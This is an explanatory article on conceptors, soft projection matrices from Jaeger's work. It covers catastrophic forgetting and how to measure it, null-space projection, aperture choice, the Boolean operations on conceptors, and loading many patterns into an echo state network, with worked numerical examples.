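# Conceptors: soft projection matrices for learning without interference and for steering language models

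## Why does learning a new task damage old ones, and what can a projection do about it?

A conceptor is a matrix that summarises a set of neural-network activations, the vectors of numbers that a layer produces from its inputs. The set usually spreads far in some directions and hardly at all in others. Multiplying an activation vector by the conceptor leaves its components almost unchanged in the directions where the set spreads far and shrinks the rest, each by its own factor between 0 and 1. Herbert Jaeger's *Conceptors* (2014) proposed the matrix as a way to make one recurrent network produce many different patterns on command. Other researchers have since applied it to deep networks that learn a series of tasks, to word and sentence representations, and to altering the behaviour of large language models while they run.

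Jaeger's usual test bed was the echo state network, a design he had developed in the early 2000s. It is a recurrent network, meaning that the activations at one time step feed back into the network at the next. With x(n) for the vector of activations at step n and p(n) for the input signal, the update is

x(n+1) = tanh(W x(n) + W_in p(n+1) + b),

where tanh squashes each number into the range between −1 and 1. The recurrent weights W, the input weights W_in and the bias b are random numbers that stay fixed. Training touches only the readout, a matrix W_out that turns activations into the output W_out x(n). Because the readout is linear, ordinary linear regression finds its best values in a single computation, which was a large attraction when other ways of training recurrent networks were slow and did not always converge.

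To store a pattern so that the network keeps producing it after the input stops, training must also change the recurrent weights, which all the patterns share. Jaeger wanted to add patterns one after another without the later ones damaging the earlier ones, and nearly every kind of network is bad at this.

### Catastrophic interference and how to measure it

Catastrophic interference, or catastrophic forgetting, is the loss of performance on earlier tasks when a network trains on a new one. Some loss is expected, since training on a new task moves the weights away from values that suited the old one. According to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024), Hinton and colleagues guessed in 1986 that the damage might be mild, because the many small weight changes could mostly cancel out in their effect on old tasks. But McCloskey and Cohen in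 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990 found that simple networks lost old material drastically after only a little training on new material. McCloskey and Cohen called this interference "catastrophic" because people forget far less in comparable conditions.

The same network can learn all the tasks if their examples arrive mixed together, so lack of capacity does not explain the forgetting. Van de Ven and Tolias (2019) measured the difference in a small experiment in *Three scenarios for continual learning*. They split MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, into five tasks of two digits each (0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on). One network, with two hidden layers of 400 units, trained on the tasks in sequence, while another of the same design always trained on the data from every task so far. They then tested the networks under three sets of rules, which differ in how much information the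 network is given about the task.

| Test setting | Question put to the network | Trained in sequence | Trained on all tasks so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | The pair is known: which of its two digits is this? | 87.19% | 99.66% |
| Domain-incremental | The pair is unknown: is this the first or the second digit of its pair? | 59.21% | 98.42% |
| Class-incremental | Which of the ten digits is this? | 19.90% | 97.94% |

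The 19.90 per cent is about what a network scores when it gets the last pair right and everything else wrong. The 59.21 per cent is close to what it would score by getting the last pair right and guessing on the other four. The task-incremental figure is much higher, partly because that setting is easier. Each task had its own output units, so training on a new pair left the old output units alone, and the network never had to tell a 2 from a 7. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022) point out in *Three types of incremental learning* that anyone who knows the task at test time could keep a separate network for each task and forget nothing. The useful question in that setting is therefore how much the tasks can share.

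Any claim that a method "prevents forgetting" needs to state the test setting, because results do not carry over from one setting to another. Elastic weight consolidation, a common method that penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, reached 98.64 per cent accuracy in van de Ven and Tolias's task-incremental test and 63.95 per cent in their domain-incremental test, but failed completely in their class-incremental test.

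The usual scores come from *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017). Here a(i, j) is the accuracy on task j after the network has finished training on task i, and T is the number of tasks.

- Average accuracy is the mean of a(T, j) over all T tasks: how good the network is at everything once training ends.
- Backward transfer is the mean of a(T, j) − a(j, j) over every task except the last. It compares the final accuracy on a task with the accuracy right after learning it. Catastrophic forgetting is a large negative value. A positive value means that later training improved the earlier tasks.
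- Forward transfer is the mean of a(j−1, j) − b(j) over every task except the first, where b(j) is the accuracy of the untrained, randomly initialised network on task j. It measures how much earlier training helps with a task the network has not yet seen.

Average accuracy alone can't distinguish forgetting an old task from failing to learn a new one. A network that learns the second of two tasks perfectly and loses the first entirely has the same average as one that learns the first perfectly and never learns the second. Some papers report "average forgetting" instead of backward transfer. *Recent Advances of Continual Learning in Computer Vision* (Qu, Rahmani and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the drop from the best accuracy the network ever had on a task, which is a slightly stricter measure. Forward transfer can also mean, more loosely, any help that earlier training gives in learning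 a later task.

A simple example shows how these scores reflect forgetting. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a small network on 20 tasks in sequence, each using MNIST digits rotated by a fixed angle. With one pass through each task's data, the average accuracy was 0.53 and backward transfer was −0.08. With five passes, average accuracy fell to 0.43 and backward transfer to −0.40, so more training on each task made the final network worse. Five passes over the same data in shuffled order gave an average accuracy of 0.89.

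### What a weight change does to an old input

The smallest case of this damage is a linear layer with two inputs and one output. Its weights W are a row of two numbers, and its output for an input x is Wx. Suppose the old task required the output 1 for the input x₁ = (1, 0), and training left the weights at W = (1, 0). The new task requires the output 0 for the input x₂ = (0.6, 0.8). The layer currently outputs 0.6, an error of 0.6.

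Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Here a step of size 1 subtracts the error times the input, 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.36, 0.48), and the weights become (0.64, −0.48). The new input now gives exactly 0. The output for the old input falls from 1 to 0.64, even though the step did not use that input.

The form of the gradient explains the drop. For a linear layer with target y and the loss ½‖Wx − y‖², Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, write the gradient with respect to the weights as

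(Wx − y)xᵀ = δxᵀ,

where δ is the vector of errors. The expression δxᵀ is an outer product, a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th error times the j-th input. Every row of it is a multiple of x, so a training step can only change the weights along the inputs that caused it. The same form holds inside deep networks, with x as the input to the layer and δ as the error signal that arrives from the layer above. Non-linear units and other loss functions alter δ and nothing else. A batch of examples gives a sum of such products, and in the convolutional layers of image networks small patches of the image take the place of x.

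For any old input x_old and weight change ΔW, the layer's new output is (W + ΔW)x_old = W x_old + ΔW x_old, so the change can harm the old output only through the term ΔW x_old. For a gradient step of size η on a new input x, that term equals −ηδ(xᵀx_old). The inner product xᵀx_old measures how far the two inputs point in the same direction. In the example it is 0.6, and multiplying it by the error of 0.6 gives the drop of 0.36.

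Orthogonal inputs, whose inner product is zero, do not interfere with each other. But inputs usually overlap. Many networks use units that never output a negative number, and two vectors of such outputs are orthogonal only if no unit is active in both.

### Keeping changes out of the used directions

If a weight change harms the old task only through ΔW x_old, one remedy is to allow only changes that make ΔW x_old zero. In the example, the only direction orthogonal to the old input x₁ = (1, 0) is (0, 1). Removing the component along x₁ from the gradient (0.36, 0.48) leaves (0, 0.48). The first step with the projected gradient cuts the error on the new input from 0.6 to 0.216, the second cuts it to about 0.078, and the weights approach (1, −0.75). Those weights satisfy both tasks, giving 1 for the old input and 0 for the new one, but plain gradient descent did not reach them.

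A projection matrix performs the deletion. It maps each vector to the nearest point in a chosen subspace (a line, a plane or their higher-dimensional equivalent through the origin), and applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. In the example, the projection matrix P has the rows (0, 0) and (0, 1), and the trimmed gradient is δxᵀP. P is called a hard projection because it either keeps or removes each direction completely.

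Many old inputs can be stacked as the rows of a matrix X. The null space of X is the set of directions v that are orthogonal to every old input, so that Xv = 0. Null-space projection restricts the rows of ΔW to that set.

This rule protects one layer, and applying it at every layer protects the whole network. The first layer receives the raw data, which do not change, so under the rule its outputs for old data do not change either. The second layer therefore receives the same inputs as before, and the same argument applies to each later layer. *Training Networks in Null Space of Feature Covariance for Continual Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) proves this for networks of any depth. The guarantee covers the old examples that went into X. Other examples of an old task are protected only to the extent that they lie in the same directions.

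Projection protects old tasks but makes new ones harder to learn, an instance of the trade-off between stability (keeping what was learned) and plasticity (being able to learn more). In the example, the layer needed several steps with the projection and only one without it. Had the new input been (2, 0), with a required output of 2.5, the projection would have removed the entire gradient and the layer would have learned nothing. Yet its output was already 2, so a small compromise might have served both tasks well. Each task also uses up directions. A layer with 100 inputs has at most 100 independent directions, and once the old inputs span all of them, the null space has no directions left.

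### When is a direction in use?

We can find X from a fixed-size summary of the old inputs instead of storing them all, which would take a lot of memory. This summary is the correlation matrix R, the average of xxᵀ over the old inputs x. The mean is not subtracted first, because the weights act on it as they do on any other part of the input. For a layer with 100 inputs, R is a 100 × 100 matrix whether there have been a thousand examples or a billion, and a running average updates it with each new example.

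The eigenvectors and eigenvalues of R show which directions the inputs use and how strongly. An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning, and its eigenvalue λ is the stretching factor. For R, λ equals the average squared size of the inputs along that eigenvector. The eigenvectors of R are at right angles to one another, so they give a complete set of axes for the inputs. No old input uses the directions with λ = 0, which make up the null space of X.

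Much of the literature uses singular values instead of eigenvalues. Singular values are the factors by which a matrix, square or not, stretches space along a set of perpendicular axes. The singular values of R are the same as its eigenvalues. With N old inputs, each eigenvalue λ of R is the square of the corresponding singular value of X, divided by N.

In real networks λ is seldom exactly zero, and Wang and colleagues call it unrealistic to count on zero singular values. They examined ResNet-18, an image network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, and found that the singular values of R in one layer ranged from about 500 down to about 0.00002. They treated a direction as unused if its singular value was at most 50 times the smallest in its layer. The singular values of these directions made up less than 5 per cent of the total in every layer, so the approximation was reasonable.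 But the factor of 50 is a choice, and changing it would change how many directions the new task could use.

If a weight change has size c along an eigenvector of R with eigenvalue λ, the average squared change in the old outputs is c²λ. Suppose the old inputs in the two-dimensional example are (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) instead of (1, 0). The eigenvalues of R are then 1 and 0.01. Under the strict rule, both directions are in use, so the layer cannot change at all. If we treat the weaker direction as free, the weights can move to (1, −0.75) as before, and the two old outputs shift from 1 to 0.925 and 1.075. That error may be acceptable, but its size depends on c as well as λ. In *Learning in the Null Space*, Pham, Vepakomma and Horváth (2026) derive a similar bound for their own method. They show that the output for any old input changes by at most the size of the weight change times the largest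 singular value of X among the directions treated as free. They penalise large weights to keep the weight change small.

A cut-off also gives full protection to one direction and none to another when their λ values are almost equal but fall on either side of it. A soft projection instead protects directions by degrees, scaling each by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on its λ. The conceptor C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹ is one such projection, with a single number α that sets how large λ must be for a direction to count as used.

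## What is a conceptor, and how is it computed?

The formula C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹ is the solution to a small optimisation problem. Jaeger (2014), in *Controlling Recurrent Neural Networks by Conceptors*, the long technical report that sets out the theory, asks for a matrix C that leaves the activation vectors x of a given set almost unchanged but is otherwise as small as possible. The cost to minimise is

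E‖x − Cx‖² + α⁻²‖C‖²,

where E stands for the average over the set and ‖C‖² is the sum of the squared entries of C. The identity matrix I would bring the first term to zero, and the zero matrix would do the same for the second. The aperture α sets the balance between them: a large α makes the size of C cheap, so C can stay close to the identity. Jaeger's short description of the result is "a regularized identity map".

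### Solving for the matrix

The first term depends on the activations only through their correlation matrix R. The error vector x − Cx equals (I − C)x, and the correlation matrix of these errors is (I − C)R(I − C)ᵀ. The average squared length of a set of vectors equals the trace of their correlation matrix, meaning the sum of its diagonal entries. The cost is therefore

tr[(I − C)R(I − C)ᵀ] + α⁻² tr[CCᵀ].

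This is a quadratic function of the entries of C with a single minimum, which lies where the gradient is zero:

−2(I − C)R + 2α⁻²C = 0.

Collecting the terms in C gives C(R + α⁻²I) = R, and hence

C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹.

The inverse always exists. R has no negative eigenvalues, so adding α⁻² to each of them makes them all positive.

C has the same eigenvectors as R. Following Jaeger, we can write σ for the eigenvalues of R (λ in the previous section). The corresponding singular value of C is

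s = σ/(σ + α⁻²).

The factor s is one half when the energy σ in a direction equals α⁻². It approaches 1 for much stronger directions and 0 for much weaker ones, but it stays below 1 for any finite energy.

C is also the linear map that best recovers the clean vector x when random noise of variance α⁻² corrupts every component. The noise adds exactly α⁻²‖C‖² to the expected error, which gives the same objective as above. *Using Conceptors to Manage Neural Long-Term Memories for Temporal Patterns* (Jaeger, 2017) points out this connection to denoising autoencoders, which are networks that learn to reconstruct clean data from corrupted data. In this interpretation, s is the signal's share of the total energy along a direction, and the map shrinks a direction when most of that energy is noise.

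In practice one runs the network, collects the activation vectors, averages xxᵀ and applies the formula. It is also possible to learn C one activation vector at a time. Jaeger's rule for this adds

η[(x − Cx)xᵀ − α⁻²C]

to C after each vector x, where η is a small step size. The first part reduces the error on the current vector and the second shrinks the whole matrix. For small steps the rule settles at the same C as the formula.

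### Two directions, an ellipsoid and a quota

The two old inputs from the previous section, (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), have energy 1 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second. Their conceptor is a diagonal matrix whose two diagonal entries depend on the aperture as follows.

| Aperture α | Energy at which s = 0.5 | s for energy 1 | s for energy 0.01 | Quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
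| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.94 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

At α = 4, the conceptor passes the strong direction and mostly blocks the weak one. At α = 10, it still passes the strong direction but halves the component along the weak one. At α = 100, it is almost the identity matrix.

The last column is the mean of the two factors, which Jaeger calls the quota. He interprets it as the fraction of the available dimensions that the conceptor occupies. In a layer of 100 units, a conceptor with a quota of 0.54 occupies the equivalent of 54 full directions, though it may partly occupy many more. A quota is hard to interpret without its aperture, since the same data in the table give quotas from 0.25 to 0.99 depending on the aperture.

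A conceptor is an ellipsoid centred on the origin. Its axes point along the eigenvectors of R and have lengths s, so it fits inside a sphere of radius 1. Jaeger (2017) illustrates this with a network of three neurons. A sine wave whose period was not a whole number of time steps drove the activations around a closed loop that extended in all three dimensions, so the ellipsoid had some thickness in each. A signal that alternated between two values produced only two activation vectors, which span a plane, so its ellipsoid was flat. An ellipsoid grows with the aperture α, but a flat one stays flat because a direction with no energy has s = 0 at every α.

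C approaches the zero matrix as α shrinks to zero, and the hard projection onto all the directions that the activations use as α grows without bound. If the activations use every direction, however faintly, that projection is the identity and filters out nothing. This was the case in Jaeger's sine wave example, where the wave excited all 100 dimensions of the network to some degree, so a hard projection onto the full span of the activations would have been useless for picking it out. With a finite aperture, the transition from blocked to open directions is gradual, and the energy must grow by a factor of 81 for s to rise from 0.1 to 0.9. But the energies in Jaeger's networks fell roughly exponentially over many orders of magnitude, so most values of s were still close to 0 or 1.

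### Why apertures from different studies do not compare

The factor s depends on σ and α only through the product α²σ. If we multiply every activation by 10, every energy σ grows by a factor of 100, so we must divide the aperture by 10 to keep the conceptor unchanged. In Jaeger's notation, C(R, α) = C(α²R, 1), which means that an aperture of α has the same effect as scaling the data by α and using an aperture of 1. The name "aperture" comes from photography, where the light that reaches the film is proportional to the square of the lens opening's diameter.

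The aperture is therefore measured in the inverse of the activations' units, and its value is meaningful only relative to their scale. Jaeger used 10 for the conceptors of four simple periodic signals, 12 and 20 for the three-neuron example, and between 630 and 1,000 for the best reproductions of four chaotic signals. *CODE-CL*, a method that uses conceptors to train image networks on a series of tasks, uses apertures of 4, 6 and 8. Jaeger's networks use tanh units, whose activations lie between −1 and 1, while the units in the image networks have no upper limit, so the smaller apertures do not show that *CODE-CL*'s conceptors are more selective than his. Summing xxᵀ over 10,000 examples without dividing by the number of examples also has the same effect as multiplying the aperture by 100.

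To compare two studies, one needs the products α²σ or, more crudely, the quotas. Within one study, we can change the aperture without going back to the data. Multiplying α by γ turns C into

φ(C, γ) = C(C + γ⁻²(I − C))⁻¹,

and two such changes in a row, by γ and by β, have the same effect as one change by γβ.

### How to choose an aperture

Jaeger stored the four chaotic signals in a network of 500 neurons and used a conceptor to filter the activations at every time step, so that the network would reproduce one signal at a time. The reproduced signal lost its detail when the aperture was too small. When it was too large, the conceptor hardly constrained the network, and the output became overexcited. Jaeger picked the best apertures by eye, then looked for measures that would find them automatically, and he recommends two.

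Attenuation is the fraction of the signal energy that the conceptor removes while the network runs. If z is the activation vector before filtering and Cz the vector after it, the attenuation is

E‖z − Cz‖² / E‖z‖².

As the aperture grows, this fraction first falls to a trough, where the best reproductions were found. This is probably because, at a good aperture, the network already produces activations that fit the conceptor, so the conceptor removes little. However, the aperture with the lowest attenuation overall may be the wrong choice. For the sine waves, attenuation fell again at very large apertures because the conceptor was approaching the identity matrix and no longer filtered anything. For signals that repeated every five steps, attenuation should have stayed flat after the trough, but it rose because a huge aperture magnified rounding errors in singular values that should have been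 zero.

The second measure, which needs no trial runs, is the rate at which ‖C‖² grows with the logarithm of the aperture. The rule is to choose the aperture at which this rate is highest. From the formula for s, each direction contributes 4s²(1 − s) to the rate. This contribution is largest at s = 2/3, so the rule tends to select apertures that leave many directions partly open. The selected apertures mostly agreed with those from the attenuation rule, but were slightly too small for the signals that repeated every five steps. This would be expected, because those signals excited exactly five directions and the ideal filter would have passed all five in full, with s at 1 rather than near 2/3.

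Jaeger calls both measures purely heuristic and says he tried dozens of alternatives, some of which worked as well. He suggests using attenuation when the conceptor is in the network's feedback loop, and the norm-based rule when it only classifies activations. For networks that learn several tasks, the important measures are how much performance on old tasks drops and how well the new tasks train, and neither rule measures these. Researchers can instead tune the aperture by experiment, like any other setting.

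The aperture need not be chosen precisely. In his 2014 report, Jaeger put the range of good apertures for the chaotic signals at about one order of magnitude, or about three if he set the conceptors' small singular values to zero. In 2017 he reported good results over two orders of magnitude for the chaotic signals and in all his other simulations up to then. These ranges are rough because he judged the chaotic signals by looking at plots. *CODE-CL* shows a similar tolerance on a sequence of five image collections, where raising the aperture from 4 to 16 changed the final average accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points and improved backward transfer from −0.25 to −0.04 points.

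### NOT, OR and AND

Conceptors become more useful when we can combine them, for example to describe the directions that any of ten earlier tasks used, or those that none of them used. Jaeger defined three operations for this and named them after the operations of logic. For conceptors C and B whose singular values all lie strictly between 0 and 1, they are

NOT C = I − C,

C OR B = (I + (C(I − C)⁻¹ + B(I − B)⁻¹)⁻¹)⁻¹,

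C AND B = (C⁻¹ + B⁻¹ − I)⁻¹.

The last two formulas look forbidding, but along a direction that is an eigenvector of both conceptors they reduce to simple arithmetic. Take the odds of a direction, s/(1 − s), in the same sense as the odds of a bet. Substituting the formula for s gives

s/(1 − s) = α²σ,

so the odds are just the energy in units of α⁻². The three operations act on them as follows.

- NOT inverts the odds. A direction with s = 0.8 has odds of 4, so its negation has odds of 1/4, which means s = 0.2.
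- OR adds the odds. If one conceptor has s = 0.8 and the other s = 0.5, the odds are 4 and 1. Their sum is 5, which gives s = 5/6, or about 0.83.
- AND adds the inverse odds. For the same two conceptors these are 1/4 and 1, with the sum 5/4. The odds are then 4/5, which gives s = 4/9, or about 0.44.

OR therefore gives a value larger than both of the originals, and AND gives a value smaller than both. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives back s.

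The definition of OR comes from adding odds, which means adding energies. If a network receives one signal half of the time and another signal the other half, and their correlation matrices are R and Q, the correlation matrix for the mixture is (R + Q)/2. Jaeger dropped the division by 2 and defined C OR B, where C and B are the conceptors of R and Q, as the conceptor of R + Q. The definition of AND then follows from OR and NOT by de Morgan's law, since "C and B" is the same as "not (not C or not B)".

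Two conceptors from different data rarely have the same eigenvectors, so their odds usually can't be added direction by direction. OR instead adds the matrices C(I − C)⁻¹, the matrix form of the odds, each of which equals α²R. For example, take two conceptors in a plane, each with s = 0.9 along its own line and s = 0 across it, with the lines 10 degrees apart. Their OR has s = 0.95 along the line halfway between them and s = 0.12 at right angles to it, so the two lines count as nearly the same direction. If each conceptor had been a hard projection onto its line, their OR would have been the projection onto the whole plane, with s = 1 in both directions, even though the lines almost coincide.

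### A common error about NOT

Jaeger introduced NOT by imagining a data set with inverted energies, weak where the original is strong and strong where it is weak. If C is computed from R with aperture α, then I − C is the conceptor of the inverse correlation matrix R⁻¹ with aperture 1/α, which agrees with Jaeger's rule that NOT inverts changes of aperture. The odds of I − C are 1/(α²σ), while a conceptor computed from R⁻¹ with aperture α has odds α²/σ, so the two are equal only if α = 1.

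*Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors* (2024) incorrectly gives R⁻¹(R⁻¹ + α⁻²I)⁻¹ as the formula for NOT with a general α. For a direction with energy 1 and α = 10, the correct formula, I − C, gives a factor of 0.01, while the paper's formula gives 0.99 and so would pass a direction that NOT should block. The error does not affect the experiments that the paper describes, which use AND. The paper computes AND from the correlation matrix (R₁⁻¹ + R₂⁻¹)⁻¹, which is correct at any aperture that the two conceptors share.

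### Which laws of logic hold

The operations NOT, OR and AND on conceptors obey many of the rules of ordinary logic, but not all. Jaeger proved that, for all conceptors, double negation and de Morgan's laws hold, and several ORs or several ANDs can be reordered and regrouped. The zero matrix behaves like "false" and the identity like "true", so C OR 0 = C and C AND I = C. Other rules fail, as the table shows for a single direction, with s = 0.8 for C and s = 0.5 for both B and D.

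| Rule in ordinary logic | Left side | Right side |
|---|---|---|
| C OR C = C | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| C AND C = C | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| C AND (C OR B) = C | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| C AND (B OR D) = (C AND B) OR (C AND D) | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| C OR (NOT C) = I | 0.81 | 1 |
| C AND (NOT C) = 0 | 0.19 | 0 |

The first failure matters most in practice. Combining a conceptor with itself doubles the odds, and since the odds equal α²σ, that is the same as multiplying the aperture by √2:

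C OR C = φ(C, √2).

C OR C is C with its aperture multiplied by √2, and C AND C is C with its aperture divided by √2. Under OR, a direction with s already close to 1 barely changes (0.99 becomes 0.995), but small values add up. If a hundred tasks each have s = 0.01 in some direction, their OR has s of about 0.5 there, although no task depends on it much. Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose. A hundred small errors on different tasks may deserve as much weight as one large error on a single task, but a hundred copies of the same task do not need a hundred times the protection.

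*Transfer between long-term and short-term memory using Conceptors* (2020) removes the problem by restoring the division that Jaeger dropped. It replaces the sum R + Q with the weighted average βR + (1 − β)Q, where β is between 0 and 1. OR then averages the odds and AND averages the inverse odds, so combining a conceptor with itself changes nothing. If β is the share of the data that went into R, the result is the same as the conceptor computed from all the data at once. Jaeger's report already contains this idea as a way to update a conceptor with new data after the old data are gone.

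An average can lower the value of a direction, which a sum never does. With equal weights, conceptors with s = 0.8 and s = 0.5 combine to 0.71, which is below 0.8. If ten tasks count equally and only one uses a direction, with s = 0.8, the average lowers that value to 0.29. This is the right result for describing a pooled set of data, but it is risky when the goal is to protect every old task, and Jaeger's sum is safer for that purpose.

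Jaeger orders conceptors by writing A ≤ B if xᵀAx ≤ xᵀBx for every vector x. He proves that A ≤ B exactly when B can be written as A OR some other conceptor. So combining a conceptor with another using OR never lowers its quota, and neither does increasing its aperture.

The failures above come mostly from intermediate values of s. Hard projections, where every s is 0 or 1, obey all but one of the rules in the table, and they obey full Boolean logic only when they share a set of axes. Jaeger's statement that the laws of logic carry over exactly to hard projections is therefore slightly too strong. For example, let C, B and D be the projections onto three different lines through the origin in a plane. B OR D is the projection onto the whole plane, so C AND (B OR D) is C. But C shares no direction with B or with D, so (C AND B) OR (C AND D) is zero.

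### When the matrices have no inverse

The simple formula for AND uses C⁻¹ and B⁻¹, which do not exist if any singular value is zero. This is common because a layer with 2,000 units needs at least 2,000 examples before R can have energy in every direction. *CODE-CL* reports that its conceptors, computed from limited samples, are often not invertible. The formula for OR fails when a singular value is exactly 1. A conceptor computed from data never has such a value, but the NOT of a conceptor with zero singular values does.

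Jaeger's solution is to replace the zeros by a small number δ, compute AND as usual and let δ shrink to zero. The limit exists and has a direct formula:

C AND B = D(Dᵀ(C† + B† − I)D)⁻¹Dᵀ.

The columns of D are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions common to both conceptors. The pseudoinverse C† inverts the non-zero singular values of C and leaves the zeros unchanged. To compute OR, one applies NOT to both conceptors, takes the AND of the results, and applies NOT again.

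The main work lies in finding D, which both Jaeger's report and *CODE-CL* do as follows:

1. Find the directions that C blocks completely, and likewise for B.
2. Build the hard projection onto each of these two sets of directions, and add the two projections.
3. Keep the directions in which the sum is zero. Neither conceptor blocks them, so they are the common ones.

A computer has to treat singular values below some threshold as zero, and the result can depend heavily on that threshold. For example, the two lines at 10 degrees to each other share only the origin, so strictly their AND is the zero matrix. But the smallest singular value of the sum in step 2 is only 0.015. If the threshold is just above that number, the procedure counts the line halfway between them as common and returns an AND with s = 0.83 along it, whereas a threshold just below it returns the zero matrix. The same problem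 arises on a larger scale in wide layers. Two conceptors that each come from 100 examples in a layer of 2,000 units will usually have no direction exactly in common, even if the two sets of examples are very similar. Jaeger recommends using the general formula with a suitable tolerance whenever there is any doubt about the matrices, but there is no theory for choosing that tolerance.

### How similar are two conceptors?

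AND finds what two conceptors have in common, but often a single number is enough. Jaeger's similarity measure simplifies to

sim(C, B) = tr(CB) / (‖C‖ ‖B‖).

This is the cosine of the angle between the two matrices if we treat each as a long list of numbers. It equals 1 for identical conceptors and 0 for conceptors that share no direction.

The same formula works on correlation matrices, and Jaeger tried that first. He drove a network with two sine waves of slightly different periods and two slightly different versions of a signal that repeated every five steps. The similarities between the correlation matrices did not agree well with intuition. The similarities between the conceptors, computed with apertures of 10 and of 10,000, showed much more clearly that the two sine waves resembled each other, that the two five-step signals did too, and that the sine waves differed from the five-step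 signals.

A calculation with three directions suggests why. Suppose one set of activations has energies 1, 0.01 and 0 in these directions, and another has energies 1, 0 and 0.01. The strong direction dominates the correlation matrices, so their similarity is 0.9999. The conceptors give more weight to the weak directions, where the sets differ, and this weight grows with the aperture. Their similarity is 0.98 at α = 4, 0.80 at α = 10 and 0.50 at α = 100, so a similarity score, like a quota, needs to be reported with its aperture. Very large apertures can instead hide differences. If both sets have some energy in every direction, both conceptors approach the identity matrix and their similarity approaches 1, however different the data.

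## How do conceptors let one recurrent network store many patterns?

Jaeger's method for storing several patterns in one recurrent network combines a single change to the shared recurrent weights with a separate conceptor for each pattern. The weight change makes up for the input once it stops, and the conceptor determines which pattern the network produces.

### Loading and recall

The starting point is the echo state network described earlier, with the update x(n+1) = tanh(Wx(n) + W_in p(n+1) + b). Loading it with a set of patterns takes four steps:

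1. Drive the network with one pattern. Discard the first activation vectors, which still depend on the network's starting state, and record the ones that follow.
2. Compute a conceptor C from the recorded vectors.
3. Repeat both steps for every other pattern.
4. Find one matrix D such that Dx(n) ≈ W_in p(n+1) at every recorded step of every pattern, and change the recurrent weights from W to W + D.

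The fourth step replaces the input with a signal that the network can compute from its own activations. This is possible because the activations reflect the recent history of the input, which is usually enough to predict its next value. Ridge regression, a linear regression that also penalises large weights, finds the D that minimises

E‖W_in p(n+1) − Dx(n)‖² + ρ‖D‖²,

where ρ sets the strength of the penalty.

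If the network has stored only one pattern, it can now run without input as x(n+1) = tanh((W + D)x(n) + b) and reproduce that pattern. If it has stored several, the activations typically wander as if at random or settle at a fixed point. Jaeger compares the stored patterns to vehicle tracks that cross in desert sand, where someone following one track can't tell which way to go at a crossing. Small errors make this worse, because each output becomes the next input and D was not trained on activations outside the stored patterns.

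The solution is to put the conceptor of the desired pattern into the loop:

x(n+1) = C tanh((W + D)x(n) + b).

At every step, C damps the components that the pattern does not use, so errors in those directions cannot build up. The readout W_out then turns the activations back into the signal. Jaeger tested this on a network of 100 neurons with the signals from his similarity test, a pair of similar sine waves and a pair of similar five-step signals. The mean squared errors were about 0.00003 and 0.00001 for the sine waves and 0.004 and 0.002 for the five-step signals, so the conceptors could separate even very similar signals.

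The method also works on less regular data. In his 2017 paper, Jaeger loaded a network of 600 neurons with 15 human movements, including a waltz, a cartwheel and three boxing punches. Each movement was a single motion-capture clip with 61 measurements per time step. He made the network play the movements in a new order by switching from one conceptor to the next, with a one-second blend at each switch. He stresses that this is only playback, not a way to control a robot's motors.

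A conceptor describes where a pattern's activations lie, but not the order in which they occur or where they begin. This matters for movements that do not repeat. In *Controlling Recurrent Neural Networks by Diagonal Conceptors*, de Jong (2021) repeated the motion experiment and found that recall from a random starting state was sometimes unpredictable. Saving the right starting state for each movement solved the problem, and the average recall error was then low for every movement except the waltz, the longest of the 15.

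### Adding patterns one at a time

The procedure above fits D to all the patterns together, so adding a pattern later would require the recorded activations of every earlier one. Jaeger's incremental version needs only the current D and the used-space conceptor A, which is the OR of the conceptors of all patterns stored so far. The free-space conceptor F = I − A describes what is left. Both D and A start at zero, and each new pattern goes through the following steps:

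1. Drive the original network, with weights W and without D, with the new pattern. Record the activations x(n) and compute the pattern's conceptor C.
2. Compute the part of the input signal that the existing weights do not yet reproduce, t(n) = W_in p(n+1) − Dx(n).
3. Fit an increment D_inc to this remaining error, using only the activations that have passed through F. The increment minimises E‖t(n) − D_inc Fx(n)‖² + ρ‖D_inc‖².
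4. Replace D with D + D_inc and A with A OR C.

With R for the correlation matrix of the new activations, the solution in step 3 is

D_inc = E[t(Fx)ᵀ](FRF + ρI)⁻¹.

A regression updates the readout weights W_out in the same way, by fitting the part of the new pattern that they do not yet reproduce.

For example, in the two-input layer from the first section, the weights (1, 0) gave 0.6 for the new input (0.6, 0.8). The target was 0, so the remaining error (target minus output) is −0.6. If F is the hard projection onto the second axis, it turns the new input into (0, 0.8). The regression, with a negligible penalty, then gives the increment (0, −0.75). The new weights are (1, −0.75), the same solution that projected gradient descent approached step by step.

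When F is a hard projection, the increment D_inc gives zero for any activation vector that lies entirely in the used space, so old patterns survive. The new pattern's activations can, and usually do, overlap with that space. The old weights respond to the overlapping part, and the increment uses the free directions to correct the result. Jaeger points out that this differs from the common strategy of giving each pattern its own orthogonal representation.

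A single pattern therefore cannot be deleted without risking damage to others. Later patterns may depend on weights that an earlier one introduced, and D alone does not show which parts each pattern depends on. The best available substitute, from Jaeger, is to subtract an estimate of the pattern's contribution, which damages other patterns to the extent that they share its directions.

### What happened as the memory filled

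Jaeger tested incremental loading on a network of 100 neurons with 16 periodic patterns. Some were sine waves and others were random sequences, and each repeated after a whole number of steps between 3 and 15. After loading the last pattern, he measured recall error as the root-mean-square difference between the recalled and original signals, divided by the original's standard deviation. A perfect copy scores 0, and a constant output at the signal's mean scores 1.

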